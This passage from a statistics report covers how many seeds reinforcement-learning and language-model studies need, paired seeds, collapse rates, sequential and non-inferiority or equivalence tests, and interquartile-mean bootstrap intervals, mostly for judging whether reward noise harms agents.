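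The same arithmetic applies to language models. If the run-to-run standard deviation is 5 percentage points, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per arm, a gain of 3 points takes 44 and a gain of 2 points takes 99. The small-sample correction adds one seed to each figure. Most of these runs take far more compute than a HalfCheetah run. With this much variation, a difference of 2 or 3 points between single runs is weak evidence about the training method.

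### When the pilot is too small

A power calculation needs a value for σ, and a pilot with few seeds can estimate it badly. Colas and colleagues give an example with bell-shaped scores whose true standard deviation is 1. Estimates from five runs are 0.06 too low on average, but errors of 0.40 are not unusual. To detect a difference of 0.9 with a one-sided test, a researcher who knew the true standard deviation would choose 17 seeds. One who underestimated it by 0.40 in both arms would choose seven, and the study's real power would be about 48%. With a two-sided test, the same mistake would lead the researcher to choose nine seeds when 21 are needed.

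An error that large is rare when both arms are taken together, but smaller errors are common enough to matter. The required number of seeds grows with the square of σ. If a researcher pools the variance from two arms of five seeds, there is a 14% chance that the calculated number will be less than half of what the study needs. With 20 seeds per arm the chance is 0.4%, which supports Colas and colleagues' advice to use at least 20 in the pilot. They also recommend running more seeds than the calculated number.

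Few researchers have enough compute for a 40-run pilot. They can instead run a smaller one and plan with a cautious estimate of the variance. Multiplying the pooled variance from two arms of five runs by 1.74 gives a value at least as large as the true variance in 80% of pilots. For two arms of 20, the factor is 1.24.

Researchers should set the other input, δ, independently of the pilot. Colas and colleagues used the observed gap of 1382 points as the difference to detect, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −360 to 3130. If the true gap were half the observed one, a two-sided test would need 47 seeds per variant instead of 13. The guide *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests using a pilot of about ten seeds to estimate the spread, and tells researchers to set δ to the smallest improvement they would care about. In a robustness study, that is the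 smallest loss that would change the decision whether to use the agent.

### Why weak studies exaggerate

Studies with low power tend to overestimate the losses they detect, because smaller measured gaps would not have been significant. In the earlier example, with a true loss of 30 points, a standard deviation of 30 and five seeds per arm, the significant losses average about 50 points.

The exaggeration grows as the true effect shrinks. With a true loss of 15 points, the power is 11% and the significant losses average about 44 points, roughly three times the true loss. With 17 seeds per arm and a true loss of 30 points, the average significant loss is only 11% too large.

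Improvements from a correction are inflated in the same way. Because journals and conferences favor significant results, the published record can exaggerate both the harm noise does and the benefit of correcting for it. Inflated estimates can also lead to underpowered replications. A researcher who planned a replication around a reported 50-point loss would train seven seeds per arm. If the true loss were 30 points, the replication would have about a 40% chance of detecting it. It would probably fail, and the failure would look like evidence against the original finding.

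### Reducing the spread with matched seeds

A researcher can also gain power by reducing the spread. One simple way is to average each run's score over its last few checkpoints, the points in training at which the policy is saved and tested. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), the scores of individual DQN runs kept changing late in training. Over the last 20 checkpoints, the typical standard deviation within a run was between 5.1 and 21.0 points, depending on the DQN variant and the task. Scoring each run by its final checkpoint alone made scores differ more across seeds.

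*Matched seeds* can further reduce the number of runs needed. The researcher trains one clean and one noisy agent with each seed and analyses the difference within each pair. If a poor set of initial weights hurts both agents, the shared effect cancels out. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) gives the general result. When both agents' scores have standard deviation σ, the variance of the mean difference falls from 2σ²/n to 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n, where ρ is the correlation between the two scores from the same seed.

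For a 20% loss and a coefficient of variation of 0.38, independent runs need 58 seeds per arm. Matched runs need these numbers:

| Correlation within pairs | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| −0.3 | 76 |
| 0 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 31 |
| 0.9 | 8 |

Sharma measured the correlation in TaxAI, a simulator in which a government learns to set taxes for 100 households. He compared governments with and without a universal basic income, using 22 shared seeds. The correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the government's objective and the outcome. When the government aimed for both high output and low inequality, the basic income lowered wealth inequality, as measured by the Gini coefficient, by an estimated 0.039. The 95% interval ran from −0.052 to −0.027 with matched seeds. Treating the same 44 runs as independent widened it to between −0.097 and 0.018, which includes zero.

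Sharma suggests that a given seed leads to a similar kind of tax system with or without the basic income, so introducing the basic income adjusts that system only locally. Reward noise may act differently, because it alters the updates from the first steps of training, and small early differences can lead two runs with the same initial weights to quite different policies. If so, the correlation between clean and noisy runs could be close to zero. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) treats the runs of different algorithms as unpaired.

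How much two runs with the same seed have in common also depends on the code. If the code draws reward noise and exploratory actions from one random generator, every noise draw changes all the later actions, and two runs with seed 7 may share little beyond their initial weights. Separate generators for the weights, the environment, the exploration and the noise keep more of the randomness in common. In the 2026 study of DQN variants, seed i of each variant started from the same generator state, and the two deep-learning variants then drew their networks' initial weights from a separate stream.

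The researcher has to measure the correlation, and a small pilot gives a poor estimate of it. An observed correlation of 0.5 across five pairs is compatible with a true value anywhere from −0.68 to 0.96. Even Sharma's lowest figure, 0.68 from 22 pairs, has an interval from 0.36 to 0.86. A cautious researcher can still match the seeds, since this does no harm when ρ is near zero, but choose the number of runs as if matched runs were independent.

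Data from matched seeds also need a paired test. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which trains language models on random rewards, uses a permutation test on the differences within pairs. If the two conditions were equivalent, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The test tries every combination of signs and counts how often the total is at least as far from zero as the observed one. With five pairs there are 32 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. Five matched seeds therefore cannot reach the 0.05 threshold, however large the loss, but six can if all the differences have the same sign.

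### Counting collapsed runs

When noise makes some runs collapse and barely affects the others, the share of collapsed runs describes the harm better than the mean does. Each run is then classified as collapsed or not, and the researcher compares two proportions. The researcher has to set the score threshold for collapse in advance, because changing it afterwards can create or remove a difference.

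Comparing proportions takes many runs. A study needs about 75 runs per arm to distinguish a collapse rate of 5% from one of 20%, or about 88 with Fisher's exact test, which is stricter and suits small counts. Distinguishing 5% from 50% takes about 15 runs per arm, or 19 with the exact test.

Comparing mean scores does not reduce the number of runs needed. In the invented example where successful runs average 180 and collapsed runs 20, a rise in the collapse rate from 5% to 20% lowers the mean from 172 to 148. The collapsed runs also raise the standard deviations to about 36 and 65. With these values, the power formula again gives 75 runs per arm, because the difference in means comes entirely from the few runs that collapsed.

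Seeing no collapse at all is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true rate is p, the chance of n runs without a collapse is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still gives this outcome a 5% chance is the one-sided 95% upper bound:

| Runs, none collapsed | Collapse rates up to |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* reports this kind of uncertainty for another yes-or-no outcome, whether an agent reaches the second phase of a task in most of its test episodes. When none of 50 seeds succeeded, the 95% interval for the probability that a new seed would succeed ran from 0% to 7.1%. Its upper end is a little higher than the one-sided bound of 5.8% because the interval is two-sided.

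With matched seeds, the informative pairs are those in which one agent collapsed and the other did not. *Probe with Participation Trophies* uses McNemar's test, which ignores the pairs that agree and checks whether the others split evenly. If only five of 30 pairs disagreed, the p-value could not fall below 0.06, even if the noisy agent collapsed in all five. The paper also warns against counting outcomes at several checkpoints as separate trials, since a run that has collapsed by one checkpoint will probably still be collapsed at the next.

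### Fitting a trend across noise levels

Robustness studies often train agents at several noise levels and compare each level with clean training. Each comparison uses only two of the arms and adds another chance of a false positive. If performance falls steadily as noise increases, researchers can instead fit one line through all the runs and test whether its slope is zero. The standard error of the slope is σ/√(Σ(ω − ω̄)²), where ω is a run's noise weight, ω̄ is the average noise weight, and the sum covers every run.

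Suppose a study runs five seeds at each of the noise weights 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, on a task with a coefficient of variation of 0.3 at every level. Comparing only the two extreme levels can detect a loss of 61% or more, as in the table above. Fitting a line to all 25 runs can detect a loss of 50% or more between those levels. Roughly half of the improvement comes from a better estimate of σ, and the rest from the runs at 0.1 and 0.3, which help estimate the slope.

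If the researcher only wanted to know whether noise at 0.4 does harm, putting all 25 runs at the two extreme noise levels would be better, because it lowers the minimum detectable loss to 35%. Runs at intermediate levels are useful when the shape of the decline matters.

The main weakness of fitting a straight line is that it assumes a steady decline. Suppose noise does nothing up to a weight of 0.3 and costs 100 points at 0.4. The fitted line falls by 20 points per step of 0.1, so it shows harm at mild levels where there is none and puts the total loss at 80 points instead of 100. A sudden decline like this is plausible in reinforcement learning, where agents may perform well despite noise until the average reward changes sign or the runs start to collapse. The researcher should therefore plot the individual runs at each level next to the line.

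A trend across noise levels can sometimes provide evidence of a loss even when a table reports no spread. In Romoff and colleagues' Pong experiment, A2C's average fell from 9.95 to −20.46 as the standard deviation of the reward noise rose from 0 to 0.3 in steps of 0.1. A straight line fitted to the four averages falls by 10.6 points per step (p = 0.012). This calculation assumes that the true decline is linear and that each average is equally uncertain. The decline cannot continue at this rate because the last average is already close to a random policy's score.

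A less demanding argument uses only the order of the averages. If noise had no effect, the four averages would have a 1 in 24 (about 4%) chance of falling in strictly decreasing order, so the table is fair evidence that noise harms A2C in Pong.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

All the sample sizes so far are fixed in advance. Training five seeds per arm, testing, and adding more seeds if the result is not significant raises the false-positive rate, because each extra test is another chance for a false positive. Five equally spaced tests at the 0.05 level have a combined false-positive rate of about 14%, a standard result for normally distributed data.

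*Sequential tests* allow repeated looks by making each one stricter. Mathieu and colleagues built AdaStop for reinforcement learning, where researchers often train several agents in parallel and receive the scores in batches. For two agents it works as follows:

1. The researcher chooses the batch size, the maximum number of batches and the overall false-positive rate.
2. The researcher trains one batch of runs for each agent and computes the gap between their total scores.
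3. The program shuffles the agents' labels within each batch many times and recomputes the gap. If the agents were equivalent, the real gap would look like the shuffled ones.
4. If the real gap exceeds a threshold, the test reports a difference and stops. The threshold is set so that each look uses up only part of the overall false-positive rate, for example about 1% at each of five looks.
5. Otherwise the researcher trains another batch, and the program repeats the test on all the scores so far, up to the maximum.

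To measure how many runs AdaStop saves, Mathieu and colleagues applied it to existing HalfCheetah scores from SAC and TD3, another algorithm for continuous control. With a limit of 20 runs per algorithm, AdaStop detected the difference in 82% of 1,000 trials and used about 12 runs per algorithm on average. Fixed-size tests had needed 15 runs per algorithm to reach 80% power on the same data. AdaStop therefore used about a fifth fewer runs on average, but researchers still have to plan for all 20 per algorithm.

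AdaStop saves more runs when the difference is obvious. In another of their comparisons on HalfCheetah, five runs per algorithm were enough to separate SAC from PPO. On Hopper, AdaStop found no difference between the same two algorithms and used the full 30 runs for each. A noise level that ruins training would therefore take few runs to identify, while one that does little harm would use all the allowed runs without a difference being detected. Mathieu and colleagues offer an option that stops early on comparisons unlikely to become significant, which reduced the number of runs on one task to ten per agent. Stopping early for this reason isn't evidence that the two agents perform equally well.

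The batches can't be too small. With three runs per agent, the scores can be divided into two equal groups in only ten distinct ways, so a single batch cannot produce a p-value below 0.1. Mathieu and colleagues advise that the batch size times the maximum number of batches be at least 30.

With small samples, AdaStop guarantees its false-positive rate only when two agents have the same distribution of scores, not just the same mean. In a simulation with equal means, one agent's scores had a single peak and the other's had a main peak and a rare second one. AdaStop reported a difference in up to 20% of trials, although its nominal false-positive rate was 5%. Noise that makes a few runs collapse produces distributions like the second agent's. Stopping early also exaggerates the measured effect, since a study is most likely to stop when chance has made the gap look large. A researcher who wants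 to know how much noise lowers performance, and not only whether it does, should keep adding seeds after the test has stopped.

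## What it takes to show that nothing was lost

A claim of robustness needs evidence that the loss in performance is small, which a test for a difference cannot provide. Figures below without a named source are this report's own calculations, which assume normally distributed scores with equal spread in both arms.

Suppose reward noise truly costs an agent 20% of its score, the coefficient of variation is 0.3, and a study trains five seeds per arm. The gap between the two means then has a standard error of 0.3 × √(2/5), or 19% of the clean mean, which is almost as large as the loss itself. A two-sided t-test at the 5% level would detect the loss in only 15% of such studies, and the rest would report "no significant difference". In about 15% of all such studies, the agents trained with noisy rewards would have the higher average score.

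"Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is the title of a 1995 paper by the statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) illustrate this distinction in *Replication of null results*. A large replication project in cancer biology had counted 11 of 15 null results as replicated because neither the original study nor the replication found a significant effect. When Pawel and colleagues checked whether both studies could rule out an effect of 0.74 standard deviations, a generous limit, only four of the 15 passed. They also point out that anyone can "replicate" a null result by running a very small study.

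*BAPR* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning in changing environments, reports a difference of 591.3 points between two agents on HalfCheetah using five seeds (95% interval from −541.7 to 1724.4). It correctly calls the result inconclusive, since the data fit a large advantage for either agent.

### The non-inferiority test

Medical researchers have the same problem when a new drug is cheaper or safer than the old one and they want to show that it works nearly as well. They use a *non-inferiority test*, which Schumi and Wittes (2011) explain in *Through the looking glass*. The test starts from the assumption that the loss is unacceptably large, and the data have to rule this out. In a study of reward noise it works as follows:

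1. Before seeing any scores, the researcher fixes the *non-inferiority margin* Δ, the largest loss that would still count as robust.
2. The researcher trains both arms and subtracts the noisy mean from the clean mean to get the observed loss.
3. The researcher adds t standard errors to the observed loss, where t is the 95th percentile of the t distribution (1.86 with five seeds per arm). The result is the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval for the true loss.
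4. The researcher claims robustness only if this upper end is below Δ.

The test wrongly indicates robustness 5% of the time when the true loss equals the margin, and less often when the loss is larger.

The invented CartPole runs from the start of the report had a clean mean of 170 and a noisy mean of 140, with a standard error of 19 points for the difference. The upper end of the interval for the drop is 30 + 1.86 × 19, or 65 points. This exceeds the margin of 17 points (10% of the clean mean), so the runs do not show robustness. Even two identical means would give an upper end of 35 points. With this much scatter, the noisy agents would have to beat the clean ones by more than 18 points to pass.

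Failing the test is not evidence of harm. *Stateful CARS* (2026), a study of language-model agents on 15 tasks, set a margin of 0.10 in advance. Four of its six variants failed only because their intervals were wider than the margin, and the paper attributes that width to too little data.

### Two one-sided tests for equivalence

A non-inferiority test sets no limit on how much better the agents trained with noisy rewards might be. It therefore suits claims that noise causes only a small loss or that noisy training does as well as clean training, since an unexpected benefit contradicts neither. A claim that noise makes no practical difference in either direction needs an *equivalence test*.

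The usual choice is the *two one-sided tests* procedure (TOST), which Schuirmann published in 1987 for comparing drugs. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives the two statistics:

t(lower) = (M₁ − M₂ + Δ) / SE

t(upper) = (M₁ − M₂ − Δ) / SE

M₁ and M₂ are the two means, and SE is the standard error of their difference. The first statistic tests whether the true difference is above −Δ, and the second tests whether it is below +Δ. The researcher declares equivalence only if both tests are significant at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that the two-sided 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% beyond one end. The two tests need no correction because both must be significant. Noise can change the spread between runs, so Welch's standard error is safer.

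A difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. Knopov and Shvai (2026) give an example in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, which applies TOST to training runs. They compared two learning rates for fine-tuning a language model, with 25 runs each. On one task the accuracies differed by 0.40 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 0.28 to 0.52. The interval excludes zero but lies well inside their margin of one point.

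Knopov and Shvai also compared two optimizers on a small image classifier, using ten matched seeds. The 90% interval ran from −0.80 to 0.77 points, so the optimizers passed the test at the same margin. When they repeated the test on every subset of five of the ten pairs, only 7% passed.

### How many seeds the tests need

If noise truly does no harm, a non-inferiority test with 5% error and 80% power needs

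n = 2(1.645 + 0.84)² (σ/Δ)² = 12.4(σ/Δ)²

seeds per arm. An equivalence test needs

n = 2(1.645 + 1.28)² (σ/Δ)² = 17.1(σ/Δ)²

The second number is larger because the interval can cross the margin at either end. To keep the total failure rate at 20%, the rate at each end can be only 10%, which raises the normal quantile from 0.84 to 1.28.

With a coefficient of variation of 0.3 and a margin of 10%, the formulas give 112 seeds per arm for non-inferiority and 155 for equivalence. An ordinary two-sided test needs about 143 to detect a 10% loss. The margin here is 0.33 standard deviations, so the equivalence figure of 155 falls between the exact sample sizes Lakens lists for margins of 0.3 standard deviations (191) and 0.4 (108).

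In a non-inferiority test, the distance between the true loss and the margin replaces Δ in the formula, so a small true loss quickly raises the number of seeds needed.

| True effect of noise | Seeds per arm, non-inferiority | Seeds per arm, equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% gain | 50 | 446 |
| none | 112 | 155 |
| 2% loss | 174 | 182 |
| 5% loss | 446 | 446 |
| 8% loss | 2,783 | 2,783 |

A study with 112 seeds per arm, a number chosen by assuming that noise causes no loss, would have only 64% power if noise reduced performance by 2%. Knopov and Shvai found the same sensitivity to the true difference when comparing two ways to train an image model. They needed 12 runs per method if the methods were identical, but about 42 if the true difference was 56% of the margin.

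The same formulas also give the smallest margin that can be tested with a given number of seeds. At a coefficient of variation of 0.3, five seeds per arm give 80% power only if the margin is at least about 52%, and 20 seeds only if it is at least about 24%. Tasks with little scatter need far fewer seeds. At a coefficient of 0.05, which PPO had on Hopper in Henderson and colleagues' data, about four seeds per arm are enough to show non-inferiority at a 10% margin. Knopov and Shvai, however, advise at least five runs per method because they found their formula unreliable below that.

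They also tested how well a pilot study can set the number of runs. They drew pilots of five runs per method from a collection of 1,000 training runs of one image classifier, then drew fresh runs for the main test. Using the pilot's variance unadjusted gave a power of 60% to 66% instead of the planned 80%. Multiplying the variance by 1.74, the cautious factor given earlier for two arms of five, raised the power to between 78% and 80% but required about 50% more runs.

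### Choosing the margin

The best basis for a margin is the practical effect of a loss. If repairing a noisy sensor costs as much as a 5% drop in a robot's output, then 5% is a sensible margin for deciding whether to repair it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which tests language models for safety, chose two percentage points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision. It notes that the same margin means different things at different baselines. A fall from 98% to 96% doubles the errors, but a fall from 70% to 68% raises them by only a fifteenth.

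When there is no practical basis for deciding how large a loss is acceptable, the loss can be measured against the gap between the agent's score and a random agent's. Drug regulators use a similar idea, which Schumi and Wittes describe. The researcher estimates how much better the old drug is than a placebo, takes the lower end of the 95% interval to be safe, and decides what share of that benefit the new drug may lose. Half is a common choice, but it can be far too lax, because it could allow a vaccine that prevents 48% of cases to replace one that prevents 96%.

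In this analogy, clean training is the old drug and the random agent is the placebo. The five clean CartPole runs averaged 170. If a random agent scores 20 (an assumed figure), training gained 150 points, but the lower end of the 95% interval for that gain is 113. A 10% margin calculated from that lower end is 11 points instead of 15. Fewer clean seeds make this margin stricter, so a researcher cannot loosen it by collecting less data.

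A margin set as a percentage of the agent's improvement over a random agent also works when the score has an arbitrary zero. In Romoff and colleagues' Pong experiment, 10% of A2C's clean score is 1.0 point, while 10% of its improvement over the random agent is 3.1 points.

A percentage margin adds uncertainty because the researcher has to estimate the clean mean. With five clean seeds and a coefficient of variation of 0.3, that estimate has a standard error of 13%. A true mean of 200 could easily appear as 230 in a pilot, and a 10% margin would then allow a loss of 23 points, or 11.5% of the true value. More seeds in the main study would not correct a margin set from the pilot.

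The researcher can avoid the problem by testing the percentage directly in the main study, which means testing whether J(noisy) − 0.9 × J(clean) is above zero. The standard error of this quantity is σ√(1.81/n), which includes the uncertainty in the clean mean. This test needs about 101 seeds per arm instead of 112. If the clean runs score above their true mean by chance, both the observed loss and the permitted loss increase, so the errors partly cancel.

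Researchers disagree about whether the margin may depend on the budget. Lakens proposes that when theory and practice give no guidance, researchers use the smallest effect they have the resources to test. With five seeds and a coefficient of variation of 0.3, this would allow a loss of about 60%. Knopov and Shvai reject this fallback and base the margin on what matters in the application. Their position suits robustness claims better, since few users would call an agent robust after it lost half its score. Margins in standard deviations have a related flaw. If noise makes runs more variable, which is itself a harm, the permitted loss increases too.

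### When agents only look equivalent

The score ceiling in CartPole can also make an equivalence test misleading. If two agents always reach the maximum score, their scores don't vary within or between agents, so they would pass at any margin, however much the noise slowed one agent's learning. In medicine, a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from an ineffective one is called *assay sensitivity*. Schumi and Wittes warn that a non-inferiority trial without it can produce a false success, whereas a trial looking for a benefit would fail to find one.

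Limits on episode length can have a similar effect. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* compares cutoffs of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps in Mountain Car, where an agent must drive a weak car up a hill. Short cutoffs hide how badly the worst agents do, so the mean looks better and the spread looks smaller. A 200-step limit gives the same result for an agent that needs 300 steps and one that never reaches the top.

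A bug can also make two arms look equivalent. If a configuration error leaves the noise switched off, both arms receive the same treatment, and with enough seeds the study will probably find them equivalent. The researcher should therefore log the observed rewards and include an arm that ought to score differently, such as one with very heavy noise. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) included a control for the same purpose when it compared ways of routing data inside a language model. A design outside the group being tested had a prediction loss 0.033 lower than the best design in the group (90% interval 0.025 to 0.041), so the measurements could detect a difference of that size.

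Rare collapses are harder to notice because a study with few seeds may contain none. Knopov and Shvai warn that missing such runs can lead to false claims of equivalence far more often than the nominal 5%.

Suppose, for example, that successful runs average 180 with a standard deviation of 10, clean runs never collapse, and noise makes 15% of runs collapse to 20. The true loss is 24 points, or 13%, which exceeds a 10% margin. With five seeds per arm, 44% of studies would have no collapsed runs, and most of those would pass the non-inferiority test. About 37% of all studies would wrongly report non-inferiority.

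The choice of baseline also matters when one study builds on another. If each of three new methods scores 9% lower than the one before, each can be non-inferior to its predecessor at a 10% margin, but the last has lost 25% of the original score. Drug-trial researchers call this *biocreep*. Comparing every method with the same clean-trained agent prevents it.

### The Bayesian alternative and the charge of arbitrariness

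A Bayesian analysis gives a *posterior probability* that the loss is below the margin, which is closer to what most readers want to know. It combines the data with a *prior*, a distribution of how plausible each loss was beforehand. With a flat prior, which favors no value, the CartPole runs give a 26% probability that the loss is below 17 points. If the two observed means had been identical, the probability would have been 80%.

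With few seeds, the probability that the loss is small depends heavily on the prior. Suppose a researcher's prior for the loss is a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10%. The prior probability that the loss is below 10% is already 84%, and a five-seed study with a coefficient of variation of 0.3 and no observed loss raises it only to 87%. Researchers should therefore report the probability before and after seeing the data, and try more than one prior.

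*Bayes factors* instead compare how well the data fit an effect of exactly zero with how well they fit a range of other effects. Pawel and colleagues applied them to the 15 null results from cancer biology and found only one case in which both the original study and the replication favored "no effect" by a factor of more than three. For robustness, the posterior probability is usually more useful, since reward noise could have an effect too small to matter.

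Both approaches need a margin, and critics object that any margin is arbitrary. The choice can change the conclusion. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, five of ten pairs of designs were equivalent at a margin of 0.02, and all ten at 0.03. A researcher who picks the margin after seeing the scores can often get the answer they want.

However, dropping the margin does not remove the arbitrary choice. With five seeds and a coefficient of variation of 0.3, any observed loss up to 44% is not significant in an ordinary test, so the number of seeds in effect sets a very loose standard. Calling two methods tied when one mean reaches 95% of the other also sets a margin, but it ignores the uncertainty in both means.

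Researchers can make the choice of margin less important by reporting the upper end of the interval, so that readers can apply their own margins. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) takes this approach for margins calculated from the data, treating them as bounds on the effects the study has ruled out and not using them to declare equivalence. Pawel and colleagues instead repeated their test across a range of margins. To match the replication project's count of 11 successes, they would have needed a margin of more than two standard deviations, so no reasonable margin would have supported the original conclusion.

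### Equivalence tests in reinforcement learning

Equivalence tests seem to be rare in reinforcement learning. *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (2026) is an exception. It uses TOST to compare the revenue of two DQN variants under stable conditions, with 20 seeds each. With that many seeds, two identical methods have an 80% chance of passing the test only if the equivalence margin is at least 0.94 standard deviations. On a task with a coefficient of variation of 0.3, that is 28% of the mean.

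A related paper on robot control, *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), uses TOST with a margin of three percentage points in the success rate. Its verdict is "equivalent" if the 90% interval lies inside the margin, "different" if it lies completely outside, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

No published study of reward noise appears to use an equivalence or non-inferiority test, although such tests are often in appendices and easy to miss. Readers who want an upper bound on the loss therefore usually have to calculate it from the published means, spreads and numbers of seeds.

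## What interquartile means and bootstrap intervals show and hide

The tests described so far compare clean and noisy training on one task. Benchmarks such as the Atari games contain dozens of tasks, and papers usually condense the results into a single score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) proposed a more stable average, the *interquartile mean* (IQM), and a way to calculate its uncertainty. Figures below without a named source were calculated for this report.

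### From raw scores to an interval

Suppose a researcher has N training runs on each of M tasks. The method then works as follows:

1. The researcher puts all tasks on one scale. In Atari games, a random agent's score becomes 0 and an average human's becomes 1. If random play scores 100 and a human scores 1,100, an agent with 600 points gets 0.5.
2. The researcher pools all M × N normalized scores and sorts them.
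3. The IQM is the mean of the middle half, after the lowest and highest quarters are dropped.
4. For each task, the computer draws N runs at random from that task's own N runs. It puts each run back after drawing it, so some runs appear several times and others not at all. It then recomputes the IQM.
5. The computer repeats the fourth step many times (Agarwal and colleagues used 50,000 repetitions). The range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results is the 95% interval.

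This is a *stratified bootstrap*, because every resample contains exactly N runs of each task. The interval accounts for chance differences between runs but treats the tasks as fixed. Agarwal and colleagues also tried resampling the tasks of a 55-game benchmark, to estimate how the agents would do on a different set of games, and the intervals became much wider. Anyone who tests a correction on five games and claims that it works for Atari games in general needs an interval that includes resampling of tasks.

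In a study of reward noise, an agent trained on clean rewards is a more useful reference for normalizing scores than a human. Each bootstrap resample should then also redraw the clean runs and recompute the scale, because the average score of the clean runs is an estimate too.

The researcher also needs an interval for the difference between clean and noisy training, because two separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear. If two independent 95% intervals have equal width and just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.006. An inconclusive interval does not show that two agents are equal. With 5 to 15 runs per game, Agarwal and colleagues found no significant difference between two Atari agents, SPR and DER, but more runs showed that SPR was better.

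When runs are matched by seed, the bootstrap should resample whole pairs. But pairing may help little on some hardware. Agarwal and colleagues trained DER twice with the same 100 seeds, and the scores of runs that shared a seed were only weakly correlated, because calculations on graphics processors are not fully deterministic.

### The case for the IQM

The ordinary mean is sensitive to a few extreme games. Two agents in the 55-game benchmark had normalized scores above 50 in the game James Bond. One such score adds 0.9 to the average over 55 games, almost as much as reaching human level in every game.

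The median of the games' average scores avoids this problem but ignores most of the data. An agent could score zero in 27 of 55 games without changing its median. The median is also biased when there are few runs. For SPR, Agarwal and colleagues found that the expected median differed by 0.05 between three and 100 runs per game, while the expected IQM differed by 0.006.

They also measured how many runs each statistic needs to detect an improvement by comparing SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. The median needed about 25 runs per game to detect a 25% improvement and 100 to detect a 10% improvement. The interquartile mean needed considerably fewer.

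Whether the IQM is more precise than the mean depends on how the scores are distributed. On a single task with bell-shaped scores, the mean is more precise. The IQM needs about 20% more runs to match it, and the median 57% more. The IQM does better than the mean when the scores have long tails. Under reward noise, though, the lower tail, which the IQM discards, may consist of the collapsed runs that the study should be looking for.

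### How many runs a bootstrap interval needs

An interval's *coverage* is the share of repeated studies in which it contains the true value. To measure it, Agarwal and colleagues trained DER 200 times on each of the 26 games in Atari 100k, a benchmark that limits training to two or three hours of play per game. They drew 10,000 smaller sets from the 200 runs, computed a 95% interval from each set, and counted how many intervals contained the score from all 200 runs. With three runs per game, the intervals for the median and the IQM were too narrow, but they were good with about ten or more. The simple percentile method described above did better than three alternatives, including two that correct for bias.

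Colas and colleagues were much less favorable to the bootstrap test because they found a 10% false-positive rate with five runs per group. They advise against using it with fewer than 10 runs in the body of their paper, and fewer than 20 in the summary. Their follow-up, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, raises the minimum to 50. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to testing programs that write software, repeats the 10% figure and recommends Welch's t-test over the bootstrap test for small samples.

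The choice of method can change the conclusion. In Colas and colleagues' pilot study of two DDPG variants, Welch's test found no significant difference, but the bootstrap interval for the difference excluded zero, running from 795 to 2692 points. The lower end may be a misprint, because the published standard deviations suggest a value near 75, but the interval would still exclude zero with that value.

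The two sets of results are compatible because Colas and colleagues tested single tasks, while Agarwal and colleagues tested a score averaged over 26 Atari games. In an appendix, Agarwal and colleagues also examined the games one at a time and found that the bootstrap needed at least 20 to 30 runs per game. For many games, coverage was still below 95% with 30 runs.

Small samples make bootstrap intervals too narrow for two reasons. First, with N runs, the spread of the resampled means is too small by a factor of √((N − 1)/N), which makes the interval 11% too narrow for five runs. Second, the bootstrap doesn't account for error in the estimated spread, whereas a t-test does so by using a higher threshold. Averaging over many tasks doesn't fix the first problem, but it largely solves the second, because overestimates of the spread on some tasks offset underestimates on others.

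Three runs on one task are an extreme example. The chance that a resample consists of the lowest run three times is 1 in 27, or 3.7%, and the same holds for the highest. Both chances exceed 2.5%, so the "95%" interval always extends from the lowest run to the highest. If scores are symmetric around the true mean, all three runs fall on the same side of it in a quarter of studies, so the interval misses the mean in those studies and its coverage is 75%.

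The table gives the approximate coverage of a 95% bootstrap interval for the mean, assuming bell-shaped scores and the same spread on every task.

| Runs per task | One task | 26 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 88% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% |
| 10 | 90% | 94% |
| 20 | 93% | 94% |

For a comparison of two groups of five runs on one task, the same calculation gives a false-positive rate of about 12%, close to what Colas and colleagues measured.

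The column for 26 tasks is too optimistic if most of the variation comes from a few tasks. If reward noise makes runs collapse in two games and barely affects the other 24, the interval for the mean is hardly more reliable than one based on two games.

Differences in the shape of the distributions cause a further problem that more seeds may not solve. In simulations, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* compared a bell-shaped distribution with a skewed one that had the same mean and twice the standard deviation. Tests of the mean had false-positive rates of around 10%, even with large samples. Tests based on ranks, which compare medians, also had high false-positive rates when one distribution was skewed, and those rates rose with sample size. Clean and noisy runs can easily differ in shape, because noise can add a tail of bad runs.

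### Rare failures and simultaneous claims

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which the bootstrap fails because the sample contains no bad runs. About 5% of DQN agents do very badly on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task, so a study with ten runs has a 60% chance of including none of them. Such a study overestimates the average score and underestimates the spread, and the bootstrap cannot correct this because it only resamples the runs in the study. In the paper's ten-run sample, four of the intervals it tried missed the true mean, as estimated from 250 runs.

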